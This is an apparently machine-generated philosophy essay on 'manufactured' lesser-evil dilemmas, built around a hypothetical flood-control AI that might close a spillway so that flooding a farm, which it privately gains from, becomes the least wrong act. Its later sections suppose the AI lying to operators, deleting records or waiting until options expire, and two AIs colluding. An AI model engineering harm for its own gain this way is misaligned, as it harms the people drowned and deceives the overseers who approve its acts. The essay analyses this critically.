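# Manufacturing Lesser-Evil Dilemmas: When an Agent's Earlier Choices Make a Harmful Act the Least Wrong One Left

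## How an earlier choice can make a harmful act the least wrong

A lesser-evil dilemma is a choice in which every act open to an agent does serious harm. Philosophers usually discuss dilemmas the agent did not create, such as coming upon a runaway trolley and having to pick the least bad response. But sometimes a person, a government or an artificial system helps create the dilemma by removing a harmless option, and later does something harmful on the ground that nothing better remains. Whether the harmful act is then justified is an old question in ethics and criminal law, and a newer one in the design of artificial agents that act over time.

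Suppose an AI controls a town's flood defences. On day 1 it can either keep a spillway (a channel that carries excess water safely past the town) in service or close it for maintenance. On day 2 a storm comes. If the spillway is in service, the AI has three options: open it, and nobody dies; do nothing, and five people in the town die; or divert the water onto a farm, and one person dies. If the spillway is closed, only the last two options remain. The AI gains something it wants, worth 10 units, if and only if the farm floods.

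| Act on day 2 | Deaths | Gain to the AI | Spillway in service | Spillway closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the spillway | 0 | 0 | available | unavailable |
| Do nothing | 5 | 0 | available | available |
| Divert onto the farm | 1 | 10 | available | available |

An agent's menu is the set of acts open to it at a given moment, and a benign option is an act on the menu that does no serious wrong or harm. The earlier choice is closing the spillway, which removes the benign option, and the later act is diverting the water once that option is gone.

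With the spillway in service, diverting is plainly wrong because it kills someone when the AI could have saved everybody. With the spillway closed, diverting leads to one death instead of five, so it is the less bad of the two acts left. In both cases, the AI moves the same gates, the same water covers the same farm, and the same person drowns. The only difference is whether the AI could have saved everybody instead. The 10 units don't count in the comparison, since a private gain to the AI is no reason for anyone to die, but they do give the AI a motive to prefer having fewer options.

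### Permissible acts and the lesser evil

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. In it, an act is required if the agent has an obligation to do it, forbidden if the agent has an obligation not to do it, and permissible if it is not forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes a traditional scheme in which every act is exactly one of required, forbidden or optional. With the spillway in service, opening it is required and the other two acts are forbidden. The scheme assumes that nobody ever has both an obligation to do something and an obligation not to do it.

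If diverting the water is permissible on the shorter menu, it presumably has a lesser-evil justification, which holds that a normally wrong act is permissible because every alternative is substantially worse. The standard illustration is the trolley case, which Judith Jarvis Thomson developed from an example of Philippa Foot's. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it down a side-track, where it will kill one workman. The flood example uses the same numbers, so anyone who accepts turning the trolley has some reason to accept diverting the water, at least if they consider only what happens from day 2 onward.

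The justification depends on more than the number of lives saved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains the word "substantially" by the victim's rights. The workman keeps his right not to be killed even when the bystander may override it, so a small net saving of life is not enough. The surviving right also explains the common view that people harmed as the lesser evil are owed compensation, and the more controversial view that they may fight back. On the usual account, a murderous attacker has lost his right not to be killed, or never had one in those circumstances, so his victim needs no greater good to justify killing him. The person on the farm has attacked nobody, so only the five lives in the town could justify the AI in flooding the farm.

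Philosophers also disagree about whether the less harmful act is required or only permitted. Most of those who reject consequentialism (the view that only outcomes determine what is right) think the bystander may turn the trolley but need not, while others think turning it is required. If such acts are only permitted, an AI facing the shorter menu could permissibly either divert the water or leave it alone.

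Everything so far depends on which alternatives count. The literature on self-defence addresses this through necessity, the rule that a defender may not use more harmful means when less harmful ones would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-defence explains that necessity compares only the means available to the defender. An expert karate blow that would harmlessly stop an attacker is not available to somebody who knows no karate, nor is a hidden trapdoor available to somebody with no evidence that it exists. The comparison can also cover more than one threat. In a variant of the trolley case, two trolleys are each heading for five people, and a bystander has time to turn only one of them. One can be turned towards a workman, the other down an empty track. Turning the trolley towards the workman seems wrong, since the bystander could save just as many people without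 killing anyone. The AI with a working spillway is in much the same position.

Comparing only the available acts is sensible, but it also creates the problem. The same encyclopedia entry gives a case in which a villain is trying to kill a victim who has both a Taser and a gun. The victim destroys the Taser and can now survive only by shooting the villain dead. Killing was unnecessary before that, and the question is whether it is necessary now. The case has nearly the same structure as the flood example, except that the villain, unlike the person on the farm, brought the danger on himself.

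### Conflicts with a right answer, and genuine dilemmas

The least wrong act available may be permissible, or it may be wrong but less wrong than the alternatives.

Many moral conflicts have a right answer. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether one should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has since gone out of his mind. One ought to return what one borrows, but the duty to protect people from harm is clearly more important here. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, it overrides the duty to return the weapon. In a genuine dilemma, neither requirement overrides the other, and the agent does wrong whatever she does. The usual example is William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi camp tells a mother to choose which of her two children will die, and says that both will die if she refuses.

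In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, Sayre-McCord (2013) restricts this second category to genuine dilemmas, in which blame or guilt would be appropriate whichever act the agent chose. A person who cannot find out which act is right is not in a genuine dilemma, and neither is one who faces a choice so terrible that no sane person could come through it undamaged. An agent who breaks a promise to save a life may owe an apology, but if breaking it was the right thing to do, she has done nothing wrong.

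The flood example with the spillway closed can be read in two ways. Perhaps the claims of the five override the claim of the one, and diverting the water on day 2 is right, although the AI's operators may owe the victim's family a good deal. Or perhaps the AI wrongs the person on the farm if it diverts the water and wrongs the townspeople if it doesn't, and diverting is the less serious wrong.

Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that a sound moral theory leaves no room for genuine dilemmas. There is a short argument in their favour. Write O(A) for "the agent ought to do A" and C(A) for "the agent can do A". A dilemma of the familiar kind consists of three claims:

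O(A), O(B), and not C(A and B).

Adding two principles to these claims produces a contradiction. The first is that "ought" implies "can", so if O(X), then C(X). The second, agglomeration, is that if O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B). The agent ought to do both acts, by agglomeration, and so she can do both, because "ought" implies "can". This contradicts the third claim. People who believe in dilemmas therefore have to reject one of the principles. Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration, and E. J. Lemmon rejected "ought implies can".

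The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dilemmas presents another argument, whose premises are harder to deny. The first is that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. The second is that whatever an obligatory act brings about is also obligatory. Since doing B means not doing A, an agent who ought to do B also ought not to do A. But the agent ought to do A as well, so A is both obligatory and forbidden.

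Both arguments begin from two conflicting obligations, but Peter Vallentyne has pointed out that dilemmas can also take another form. In an obligation dilemma, more than one act is obligatory and the agent cannot do them all. In a prohibition dilemma, every act the agent can perform is forbidden. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with a mother who had nobody else, faces an obligation dilemma, if he faces a genuine dilemma at all. Sophie's case is usually classed as a prohibition dilemma. In *Two types of moral dilemmas*, Vallentyne (1989) argues that the case against the possibility of obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against prohibition dilemmas.

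His reason becomes clearer in Vallentyne (1992), in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, where he separates two senses of "obligatory". In the strong sense, an act is obligatory if it is permissible and no alternative is. Two incompatible acts cannot both meet that condition, because each would have to be permissible while making the other impermissible. In the weak sense, an act is obligatory if no alternative is permissible, whether or not the act itself is. When every act is forbidden, every act is obligatory in the weak sense, and there is no contradiction in that. Vallentyne's example is a club whose rules absolutely forbid breaking a promise. A member who makes two conflicting promises will break the rules whatever he does. (This member brought the trouble on himself, which makes his dilemma self-imposed; Sophie's comes from the guard.)

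For Vallentyne, the central question is whether morality could resemble the club's rules, and logic alone cannot settle it. The answer depends on whether the standard of permissibility is comparative. A comparative standard, such as "do whatever leads to the fewest deaths", judges acts against one another in a way that guarantees at least one is permissible. A non-comparative standard sets a fixed requirement, such as "kill no one, and let no one in your care drown", and in some situations no available act meets it.

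The moral effect of closing the spillway depends on which standard applies. Under the fewest-lives standard, diverting the water is forbidden while the spillway works and permissible once it is shut, so the earlier choice changes the moral status of the later act. Under the fixed standard, diverting is forbidden in both cases. Closing the spillway then removes the AI's only way to avoid doing wrong, which puts the AI in a prohibition dilemma but does not permit it to flood the farm.

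### Why the question arises for AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what goal people should give an AI that may surpass human intelligence. One candidate, which he calls moral rightness, is to build the AI to do whatever is morally right and rely on its superior abilities to work out what that is. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Haggstrom, 2014) summarises this as the hope that the AI will succeed at a task in which humans have so far failed. In Bostrom's less demanding version, moral permissibility, the AI would choose among morally permissible acts one favoured by humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

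The freedom that the permissibility version leaves depends on which moral theory is true. If morality consists of a few constraints, many acts will satisfy them and people can choose among those acts as they wish, but if it requires the best possible outcome, they may have almost no choice left. Bostrom's worrying example is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which an act is permissible only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. An AI that followed this theory might convert the whole accessible universe into machinery for producing pleasure, killing everyone in the process. Bostrom would prefer to reserve the Milky Way for humanity, which he thinks would reduce the total by only a tiny fraction. Haggstrom shares the preference but doubts that it gives morality much weight. Because the two plans differ only in what happens inside the Milky Way, he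 considers the pleasure produced elsewhere irrelevant to the choice between them.

The utilitarian definition judges an act against the other feasible acts, and an AI's earlier choices help determine which acts are feasible later. Closing a spillway for maintenance is ordinary work that, by itself, hurts nobody. With the spillway closed, diverting the water on day 2 may count as the best act still feasible. An AI told to choose the permissible act it prefers could therefore bring about an outcome that was impermissible at the start. Whether it has reason to steer towards that outcome depends on how its decision rule treats the two days together. In Bostrom's proposal the preferences are humanity's, and humanity would presumably not want the farm flooded, but the structure of the problem is the same whoever holds the preferences.

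Telling an AI to stop when in doubt does not remove the difficulty. Bostrom suggests that an AI built to follow morality might shut itself down if it found no objective morality to follow, and Haggstrom also mentions shutdown, or some other default action that people have judged harmless. The consequences of such a default depend on which options are available. Once the spillway is closed and the storm is overhead, shutting down is the same as doing nothing, and five people die.

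## What counts as manufacturing a dilemma

An AI that closes a spillway hasn't necessarily engineered a dilemma. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander imagines a clearer case of engineering one in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* (2011). Alice despises a farmer, Ben, and wants to flood his land. She blows up a dam upriver while standing next to a valve that can divert the river onto his farm. If she leaves the valve alone, the water will hit a town and kill people. She diverts it, and when a prosecutor charges her with destroying Ben's property, she pleads that she chose the lesser evil.

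If the danger to the town was part of her plan, Alice manufactured her dilemma. An agent does this when four conditions hold:

1. A benign option existed, or would have existed when the time came to act.
2. The agent's earlier choice removed or spoiled that option.
3. The later act was wrong on the old menu and is the least wrong act on the new one.
4. The agent made the earlier choice in order to bring about that change.

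Before the explosion, Alice could have left the river alone without hurting anyone. Afterward, leaving it alone would have drowned the town, so flooding the farm was the least bad thing she could do, which is what she wanted.

### What each condition excludes

Suppose a landslide has already blocked the spillway channel when the AI closes the gate, hoping to leave itself no choice but to flood the farm. The AI has a bad motive, but it had no benign option left to remove, so the first condition is not met. The words "or would have existed" cover options that are not yet available. An AI removes such an option if it cancels the delivery of a replacement gate due the day before the storm.

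Now suppose the landslide comes after the AI has decided to keep the spillway in service. The AI may welcome the landslide but did not cause the change, so the second condition fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dilemmas counts a dilemma as self-imposed only if it arises from the agent's own wrongdoing, which rules out both Sartre's student and Sophie.

The third condition can fail in two ways. If the farm is empty and its owner has agreed to take floodwater, diverting the water was never wrong. If seven people live there, diverting kills more people than doing nothing, so closing the spillway has not made diverting the least wrong act. The phrase "least wrong" leaves open whether the act becomes permissible, because under a fixed standard it remains impermissible.

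The fourth condition excludes the case where an AI closes the spillway because the gate is cracked and a storm then arrives. It also excludes a version of Alice who blew up the dam only to get enough water and thought of her defence afterwards. She would be no better a person, but she would not have set out to make the flooding excusable. Manufacturing a dilemma is a form of norm avoidance because of the agent's purpose. Norm avoidance means triggering an exception to a norm in order to do what the norm forbids without counting as violating it.

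### Grades of fault

Agents also create dilemmas knowingly, carelessly or by bad luck. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on for their criminal law, grades culpability by four mental states. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists them, from most to least culpable, as purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. A dilemma created without fault would fall below these, in a fifth grade.

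| Grade | The AI's state of mind when it closed the spillway |
|---|---|
| Purposeful | It wanted flooding the farm to become the least wrong act |
| Knowing | It wanted to save running costs, and was practically certain that a storm would force it to flood the farm |
| Reckless | It wanted to save running costs, and ignored a serious risk of a storm that it knew about |
| Negligent | It wanted to save running costs, and failed to check the forecast as a careful operator would |
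| Faultless | It made a necessary repair in the dry season, after checking a forecast that turned out to be wrong |

Only the purposeful AI has manufactured its dilemma. The knowing, reckless and negligent ones have imposed a dilemma on themselves through a lesser fault, and the faultless one has done nothing wrong.

The grades are harder to apply than the table suggests, because a person can be at fault about one thing and not another. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, describes a man whose camper van has a defective muffler. The muffler starts a forest fire, and he burns a firebreak to limit the damage. He could have been negligent about the muffler, the spark, the fire, the danger to a town, or the chance that all this would justify him in burning a field. He could also have been careless about the muffler without having any reason to foresee the rest.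 Robinson thinks the fault that matters is fault about the eventual offence. Similarly, he argues that someone who means to get drunk doesn't thereby mean to kill a pedestrian, and may not even be reckless about it.

An AI that skipped an inspection in March, and therefore had to close the spillway in November, was negligent about the inspection. Whether it was also negligent about a resulting drowning depends on what it could have foreseen in March.

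People disagree about how much fault should count against the agent. DeGirolami (2009), in *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils*, defends denying a legal defence to people whose purposeful, knowing or reckless crimes directly created the choice. It makes sense for a definition of manufacture to include only dilemmas created on purpose, because purpose affects when they occur. A careless AI closes the spillway at times unrelated to the farm, while a purposeful one closes it before storms.

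### Ways to close an option

The simplest way to manufacture a dilemma is to destroy the means of doing less harm, as the victim in the earlier example does when he destroys his Taser and keeps his gun.

An agent can also let an option lapse while it is busy with something else. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes a rescue agent whose user has told it to save a victim called John. A version that simply looks for the best overall result makes a detour to save Sheila and misses John's deadline, even though it doesn't want John to die. A version with a rule against crossing hazardous ground still goes to Sheila. The paper's "dutiful" version first checks whether the detour would leave John's rescue feasible. It declines the detour, and can save someone else, Max, on the way to John.

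Alice instead made inaction harmful. She could still do nothing after the explosion, but doing nothing meant letting the town flood. The guard does the same to Sophie by punishing a refusal to choose. The definition reads "removed or spoiled" so that it covers cases like these.

On moral views that contain a threshold, an agent can make a harmful act permissible by raising the stakes. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome. Many add that such acts become permissible once enough lives are at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes an awkward consequence, which it credits to Alexander. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives and 999 people are in danger. It may then be permissible to pull one more person into danger, reach the threshold, and save all 1,000 by killing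 one innocent person. Whether this counts as manufacture depends on whether refusing to kill was a benign option when 999 people would die as a result. It was if letting people die does not wrong them, and many deontologists do treat killing and letting die differently. Manufacture also need not be selfish, since the agent's aim here may be to save the 999.

An agent can also manufacture a dilemma on a smaller scale by making a binding commitment. A doctor who has promised to attend a friend's wedding but wants to miss it can promise to cover the emergency ward that night. Breaking her promise to the friend is then the lesser wrong.

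Some people disable themselves in order to cause harm. In one of Alexander's cases, Decina knows what times of day he has seizures. He wants to kill Dana, so he skips his medication and takes her for a drive when a seizure is due, in a car with no airbag on her side. In another, Molly can't bring herself to stab her cabin mate, so she stands across the cabin holding out a knife and waits for a heavy swell to throw her forward. Alexander counts both as murderers, but neither faces a dilemma, because neither is choosing anything at the fatal moment. To manufacture a dilemma this way, an agent must disable itself only in part, so that it can still choose the harmful act. For example, an AI could delete the access code for the spillway, or its own record that the spillway exists, and still be able to flood the farm.

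Finally, an agent can provoke someone else. In Alexander's example, Bertha writes to Ben that she will kill him the next time she sees him. When they meet, he draws a gun in fear of his life, as she had hoped, and she shoots him first. Alexander treats Ben as innocent because Bertha has duped him. But when a gunman merely taunts a farmer into drawing, Alexander blames the farmer for the attack, because a taunt doesn't justify a murderous one.

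Provocation also shows why the third condition matters. In Alexander's example, Frank wants Frida dead, so he visits the Mob, who also want her dead, hoping they will threaten to kill him unless he kills her. They make the threat, and he kills her. Killing her ends one life to save one, so it is not the lesser evil. Frank pleads duress, which is an excuse for doing wrong under pressure, not a claim that the act was the lesser evil.

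### Dilemmas built to order

Designers of training simulations deliberately create dilemmas for other people, and have had to work out exactly what a dilemma requires. In *Un modèle de génération de dilemmes de prohibition et d'obligation*, Benabbou, Lourdeaux and Lenne (2018) present software that automatically generates dilemmas for learners in a virtual environment, with driving as the test case. They adopt Vallentyne's distinction between obligation and prohibition dilemmas and give conditions for each.

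For an obligation dilemma between two acts, a₁ and a₂, omitting either must have bad consequences, and the learner must be able to do one but not both. For a prohibition dilemma, three things must have bad consequences:

a₁, a₂, and (not a₁ and not a₂).

When every available act is bad, the obvious way out is to do nothing. The third item is there because the designers have to make doing nothing bad as well.

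The software also has to look for exits further along. It works from a diagram of causes and effects in which a "barrier" is an action that stops one event from leading to the next. Braking at a red light, for example, is a barrier between approaching the light and breaking the highway code. If another barrier lies between an act and its bad consequence, the program discards that act, because the learner could still escape. It then looks for pairs of necessary actions that require incompatible states of the world, such as a vehicle that has stopped and one that has not. In the worked example it finds a car that is aquaplaning towards a red light. Braking risks losing control of the car, and not braking means running the light. The planner then steers the simulation until the learner's car is aquaplaning and the light is red. (This prototype found obligation dilemmas only. The search for a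 prohibition dilemma came back empty.)

Benabbou and colleagues described nine driving situations to 67 people in an online questionnaire. The software generated six of them, and the other three were ordinary. For the generated situations, 60% said there was no solution without negative consequences, against 12% for the ordinary ones. But 58% said the generated situations had a good solution. Since 60% and 58% add up to more than 100%, some people must have given both answers. They evidently thought a choice could have negative consequences and still be good, which is roughly how a lesser-evil justification works.

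Participants also hesitated less than the researchers had expected, partly because they saw options that the model did not include. One person pointed out that most modern cars have systems to prevent loss of control when aquaplaning, and said they would just brake. Somebody who manufactures a dilemma to justify a harmful act faces the same difficulty, because the act was not the least wrong one available if they overlooked even one better option.

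### A formal definition, and what it omits

Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, define a dilemma in logic. Their full version covers groups of agents and limits on what each will sacrifice. For a single agent with no such limit, it comes to this. In a given state, an agent faces a dilemma between the statements in a set X if:

(a) for every action the agent can take, there is a statement in X that the action guarantees will be true; and

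(b) no smaller non-empty part of X meets condition (a).

Let T be "the five townspeople die" and F be "the person on the farm dies". With the spillway closed, doing nothing guarantees T and diverting guarantees F, so (a) holds for the set {T, F}. Neither T nor F alone satisfies (a), so (b) holds too, and the AI faces a dilemma between T and F. With the spillway in service, opening it guarantees neither T nor F, so the AI doesn't face that dilemma.

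However, the definition doesn't require the statements to describe anything bad, so whoever chooses them has to supply the moral content. If we add Z, "nobody dies", the AI with a working spillway faces a three-way "dilemma" between T, F and Z.

An agent can also lack a harmless option without facing a dilemma. In Naumov and Yew's main example, one action kills Alice and another kills Bob. They then add a neutral action, after which one of the two dies but the agent does not determine which. By their definition, the agent no longer faces a dilemma, because she can avoid consciously choosing the victim.

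Naumov and Yew define a dilemma as a property of a state, so who created the situation doesn't affect whether it is a dilemma. The AI has the same actions with the same results whether it closed the spillway itself or a landslide blocked it, and the definition gives the same answer in both cases. Blameworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the transition from one state to the next. An agent is to blame for a statement if the statement is true and she had an action that would have prevented it. The AI can be to blame for "the spillway is closed" under this definition, since it could have kept the spillway in service.

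Combining the two ideas captures the AI's part in removing the benign option, but not why the AI removed it. The AI that closed the spillway to drown the farmer and the AI that closed it to mend a crack are equally to blame in this sense, if both could have left it open, so purpose would have to be added separately.

### Lies, labels and coercion

An AI that tells its operators a working spillway is broken has lied about a dilemma rather than manufactured one. The harmless option still exists, so flooding the farm is as wrong as before, although the operators who approve it may be blameless. Honest ignorance also leaves the option in place. *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* (2018) uses the term "moral quasi-dilemma" for a situation in which every course of action the agent knows about breaks some moral requirement, and the agent isn't immediately aware of one that breaks none.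 A harmless course may still exist, and the agent may have missed it because there were too many plans to search. Deliberately deleting the record of the spillway is different, because the agent then makes an option unavailable to itself.

Relabelling options changes even less. Naumov and Yew discuss a remark by a Mercedes-Benz manager that a self-driving car should put the people inside it first, a policy the company later retracted. In their example, a car bound by that policy never considers swerving into a bus, because the crash is certain to kill its own passengers, but it is still able to swerve. In the same way, an AI might classify opening the spillway as "outside normal operations" and then compare only the other two options. If it can still open the spillway, doing so remains an option, and flooding the farm is not the least wrong act.

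Coercion does remove options, but the person who removes them isn't the one who has to choose. Bazargan's (2014) definition in *Moral Coercion* comes close to manufacture. A wrongdoer deliberately makes it impossible for someone to prevent both of two harms to third parties, to give that person a moral reason to choose the lesser harm, which the wrongdoer wants. In one of his cases, a villain on a roof wants to kill a man in the alley below but has no clear shot. She instead throws a bomb towards thirty children, expecting a passer-by to grab it and throw it in the only direction that will save them, which is towards her target.

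The passer-by has not manufactured the dilemma. If the villain and the passer-by were the same person, the case would be very close to Alice's. The main difference is that a coercer removes an option to give another person a motive to do the lesser harm, whereas Alice already has a motive and removes the option to get a justification.

In *Moral Blackmail and the Family*, Keller (2016) describes how people use the same tactic in ordinary life, arranging a relative's circumstances so that it would be wrong for her to do anything but what they want. He says they often do this to keep women and girls caring for vulnerable family members. He argues that policymakers also do it when they shift duties of care onto families.

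### Three hard cases

Suppose the spillway gate is cracked, which gives the AI a good independent reason to close the spillway for repairs, but the AI also stands to gain if the farm floods. It has manufactured the dilemma if the crack is a pretext, but not if the crack is the only reason it acts on, even if it foresees the storm. Alexander makes a related distinction about a woman who walks through a park at night with a gun, ready to shoot anyone who tries to rape her. He thinks her readiness to shoot does not make the walk culpable, but hoping for an attack might. Likewise, an AI that is prepared to flood the farm if necessary differs from one that hopes it will be necessary.

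It is hardest to classify an AI that acts on both reasons when either would have been enough. The timing helps. If the repair could safely have waited until after the storm, the crack explains why the AI closed the spillway at some point but not why it chose that day. If the repair couldn't wait, the AI would have closed the spillway anyway, and it seems more accurate to say that it had a bad motive for a justified act than that it engineered the dilemma. (How anyone could establish an AI's motives is a further problem.)

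The AI might also manufacture the dilemma just by waiting. Suppose the spillway gate takes six hours to open and the AI watches the storm approach until it is only five hours away. If the AI waited so that the option of opening the gate in time would expire, its waiting meets all four conditions. Some philosophers will say that letting an option expire is less bad than destroying it, just as many say that letting someone die is less bad than killing. That difference would affect how wrong the earlier choice was, but not which options the AI has left. Without the requirement of purpose, the definition would cover far too many cases of waiting, since agents let options expire all the time, often because they are waiting for better information.

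In the last case, a maintenance AI closes the spillway, and a second AI, which controls the gates, floods the farm. If the maintenance AI acted to force the second to flood the farm, this is Bazargan's moral coercion, and the second AI is in the position of the passer-by in the alley. If they planned it together, it makes sense to treat them as one agent that has manufactured its dilemma. Similarly, in Naumov and Yew's logic, two self-driving cars that decide jointly can face one shared dilemma instead of two separate ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on dilemmas suggests a test for when it is legitimate to treat a group as one agent. A group can have obligations of its own only if there is, or should be, some central standpoint from which it makes decisions.

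If the two AIs share no plan and neither has a bad purpose, nobody has manufactured a dilemma, even though a person has died and each AI can blame the other. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021) considers a similar case, in which two people in turn can throw a stone at a window and the second doesn't know whether the first has thrown. The paper holds that this uncertainty doesn't relieve the second person of responsibility, because their throw might have been the one that mattered. It also argues that when agents don't know which situation they are in, anyone assigning responsibility must choose between ensuring that somebody is always responsible and ensuring that every agent always has some way to avoid responsibility. A town that splits its flood defences between two AIs faces the same choice, and if it chooses the second option, nobody may be responsible for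 the drowning.

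## Whether past fault changes what one ought to do now

Suppose a man promises to help one friend move house on Saturday. Then, knowing he can't keep both promises, he promises to spend that day driving another friend to a distant airport. He has plainly done something wrong, but it is harder to say what he ought to do on Saturday, when it is too late to take the second promise back. Perhaps his fault has left him with no right thing to do, or perhaps he can still act rightly. An AI that closed its spillway on day 1 is in much the same position on day 2.

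According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dilemmas, philosophers who believe in genuine dilemmas attach little importance to whether a dilemma is self-imposed or imposed by the world or other people, because they think innocent people can face dilemmas too. The difference matters more to philosophers who deny this, because they disagree about whether a person's own wrongdoing can put them in a genuine dilemma.

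### Aquinas on being trapped by one's own fault

Medieval theologians and canon lawyers called a person "perplexed" if he seemed bound to sin whatever he did. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas distinguished being perplexed *simpliciter*, or outright, from being perplexed *secundum quid*, which here means because of some prior fault. According to Mann's *Moral Dilemmas in Medieval Thought*, a review of M. V. Dougherty's history of these debates, Aquinas held that dilemmas due to prior fault exist but outright dilemmas don't.

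A standard example is Jephthah, a military leader in the Bible. He vows that if God lets him defeat his enemies, he will sacrifice the first creature he sees when he gets home, which turns out to be his daughter. He must either kill her or break his vow to God, a choice he would not have faced if he had not made so rash a vow. Aquinas treats a blameless person differently. If someone has poisoned the wine that a priest is obliged to finish at mass, Aquinas holds that the priest is not trapped, because the duty to finish the wine does not extend to poisoned wine.

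Some recent philosophers have read Aquinas as supporting the view that innocent people face dilemmas, but Dougherty (2004) argues in *Moral Dilemmas and Moral Luck* that he does not. Mann once doubted that Aquinas held that only prior fault produces dilemmas, but now thinks Dougherty has powerful evidence that he did. Jephthah's case remains awkward for this reading because Aquinas implies in one article of the *Summa theologiae* that Jephthah should not keep his vow, and in the next that everyone must keep every vow. Mann thinks the two passages can be interpreted either way.

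It is also unclear whether Aquinas thought the guilty person has a way out, and Dougherty finds no answer in Aquinas's writings. By the time of Johannes Capreolus (d. 1444), some of Aquinas's followers held that there is always a way out and that nobody ever needs to commit the lesser of two evils. Earlier commentators on canon law also thought the principle "choose the lesser evil" was unnecessary, since they believed at least one of a person's options is always good. On this view, the principle is also dangerous because it encourages people to think they may sometimes choose evil.

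### Donagan and Hill on guidance for the guilty

Alan Donagan, a twentieth-century moral philosopher, believed that moral rules hold absolutely, and that their apparent exceptions are conditions built into the rules. He accepted that people can impose dilemmas on themselves, but denied that this shows any deep flaw in moral theory. People who break a theory's rules may end up in situations where they can no longer satisfy them, but that doesn't make the theory defective.

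Thomas Hill, who also doubts that there are genuine dilemmas, thinks a moral theory should do more. He argues that morality allows for the fact that people are often guilty, but still requires each of them "to act rightly from that point on". So many people do wrong that a theory with no advice for them would have little practical use. On his view, the man with two promises has a right thing to do on Saturday. If one promise matters more, he should keep that one. If they matter equally, philosophers who deny that there are genuine dilemmas usually say that he should keep either one, and that he does no further wrong by breaking the other.

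The two views are closer than they look, because Donagan asks whether the theory is at fault and Hill asks what the agent should do next. Donagan could agree that the man should keep the more important promise. They differ over whether he does wrong on Saturday by breaking the other promise, or did wrong only when he made it. This disagreement is central to manufactured dilemmas, because if Hill is right, the later act can be blameless in itself, however bad the earlier choice was.

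Even if the man ought to feel guilty, that doesn't settle whether he is doing wrong now. Bernard Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus both argued that people in hard conflicts rightly feel guilt whatever they choose, which suggests that they do wrong whatever they choose. Opponents reply that regret may be enough. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without sufficient anaesthetic will deeply regret the pain, but she has done nothing wrong. Guilt is even weaker evidence in a self-imposed dilemma, since the man already has reason to feel guilty for making a promise he knew he couldn't keep.

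### Marcus's duty to avoid conflicts

Marcus, a logician, believed in genuine dilemmas but denied that they make a moral code inconsistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is a possible world in which people can always obey all of them. A defence lawyer, for example, has to keep her client's secrets and be candid with the court. These duties conflict if her client commits perjury, but they are consistent because there could be a world in which clients never lie.

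As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, this is no comfort to a lawyer whose client has just lied. But Marcus also drew a practical lesson from it in her 1980 paper *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency*. She argued that people have a second-order duty, meaning a duty about their other duties, to arrange their lives and institutions so that conflicts arise as rarely as possible. The man broke it when he made the second promise. (Some legal theorists propose a similar duty not to create the conditions of one's own defence.)

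Marcus's duty helps explain what is wrong with closing the spillway, even if nobody objects to the maintenance itself. On day 2 the AI could have met all its obligations, and its action made that impossible. But the duty can't be absolute, since few people would think that avoiding conflicts between obligations is a good reason never to make a promise or have a child. The duty also doesn't settle what the AI should do once the spillway is closed and the storm has arrived.

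### Obligations that apply after a wrong

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* defines a contrary-to-duty obligation as an obligation about what ought to be the case if something wrong is true. For example, you should apologise if you have hurt a friend, and you must pay a fine if you don't return a library book on time. People do neglect their duties, and what they do afterwards still matters.

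Logicians have found these obligations surprisingly difficult to formalise. James Forrester's "gentle murder" case, from 1984, is one of the best-known examples. Keeping O for "ought", write m for "Smith murders Jones" and g for "Smith murders Jones gently". The argument runs as follows:

1. O(not m): Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If m, then O(g): if Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently.
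3. m: Smith does murder Jones.
4. O(g), from 2 and 3.
5. Necessarily, if g, then m, because murdering someone gently is a way of murdering him.
6. O(m), from 4 and 5.

So Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the first line. Richard Robinson's *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"* calls the argument's two rules apparently innocuous. The trouble must come either from the logic or from how the logic represents the rules.

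The error may be in the step from 5 to 6, which relies on the principle that whatever an obligatory act brings about is also obligatory. One of the arguments against genuine dilemmas used the same principle. Someone who rejects it can say that Smith has an obligation about the manner of the killing but no obligation to kill. The error could also be in the step from 3 to 4, which turns a conditional obligation into an unconditional one as soon as its condition is true.

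José Carmo and Andrew Jones restrict the step to 4. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they write O(B/A) for an obligation to do B, if possible, in any context where A is fixed. They distinguish what is fixed given the agents' decisions from what would be fixed whatever the agents had decided. Suppose you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday and then decide not to. Their system implies that ideally you ought to keep the promise and not apologise, but that you actually ought to apologise when you see her on Saturday. The encyclopedia article objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here. It suggests that you have ordinary obligations at different times, to keep the promise while you still can and to apologise once it is settled that you won't.

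On either account, the obligation to kill gently does not make the killing permissible. It means only that a gentle murder is better than a brutal one. Smith can't treat his decision to murder Jones as fixed, because he can still change his mind. If he murders Jones gently, he meets one obligation but breaks a much more important one. Similarly, paying the fine for a late library book doesn't make it right to have kept the book.

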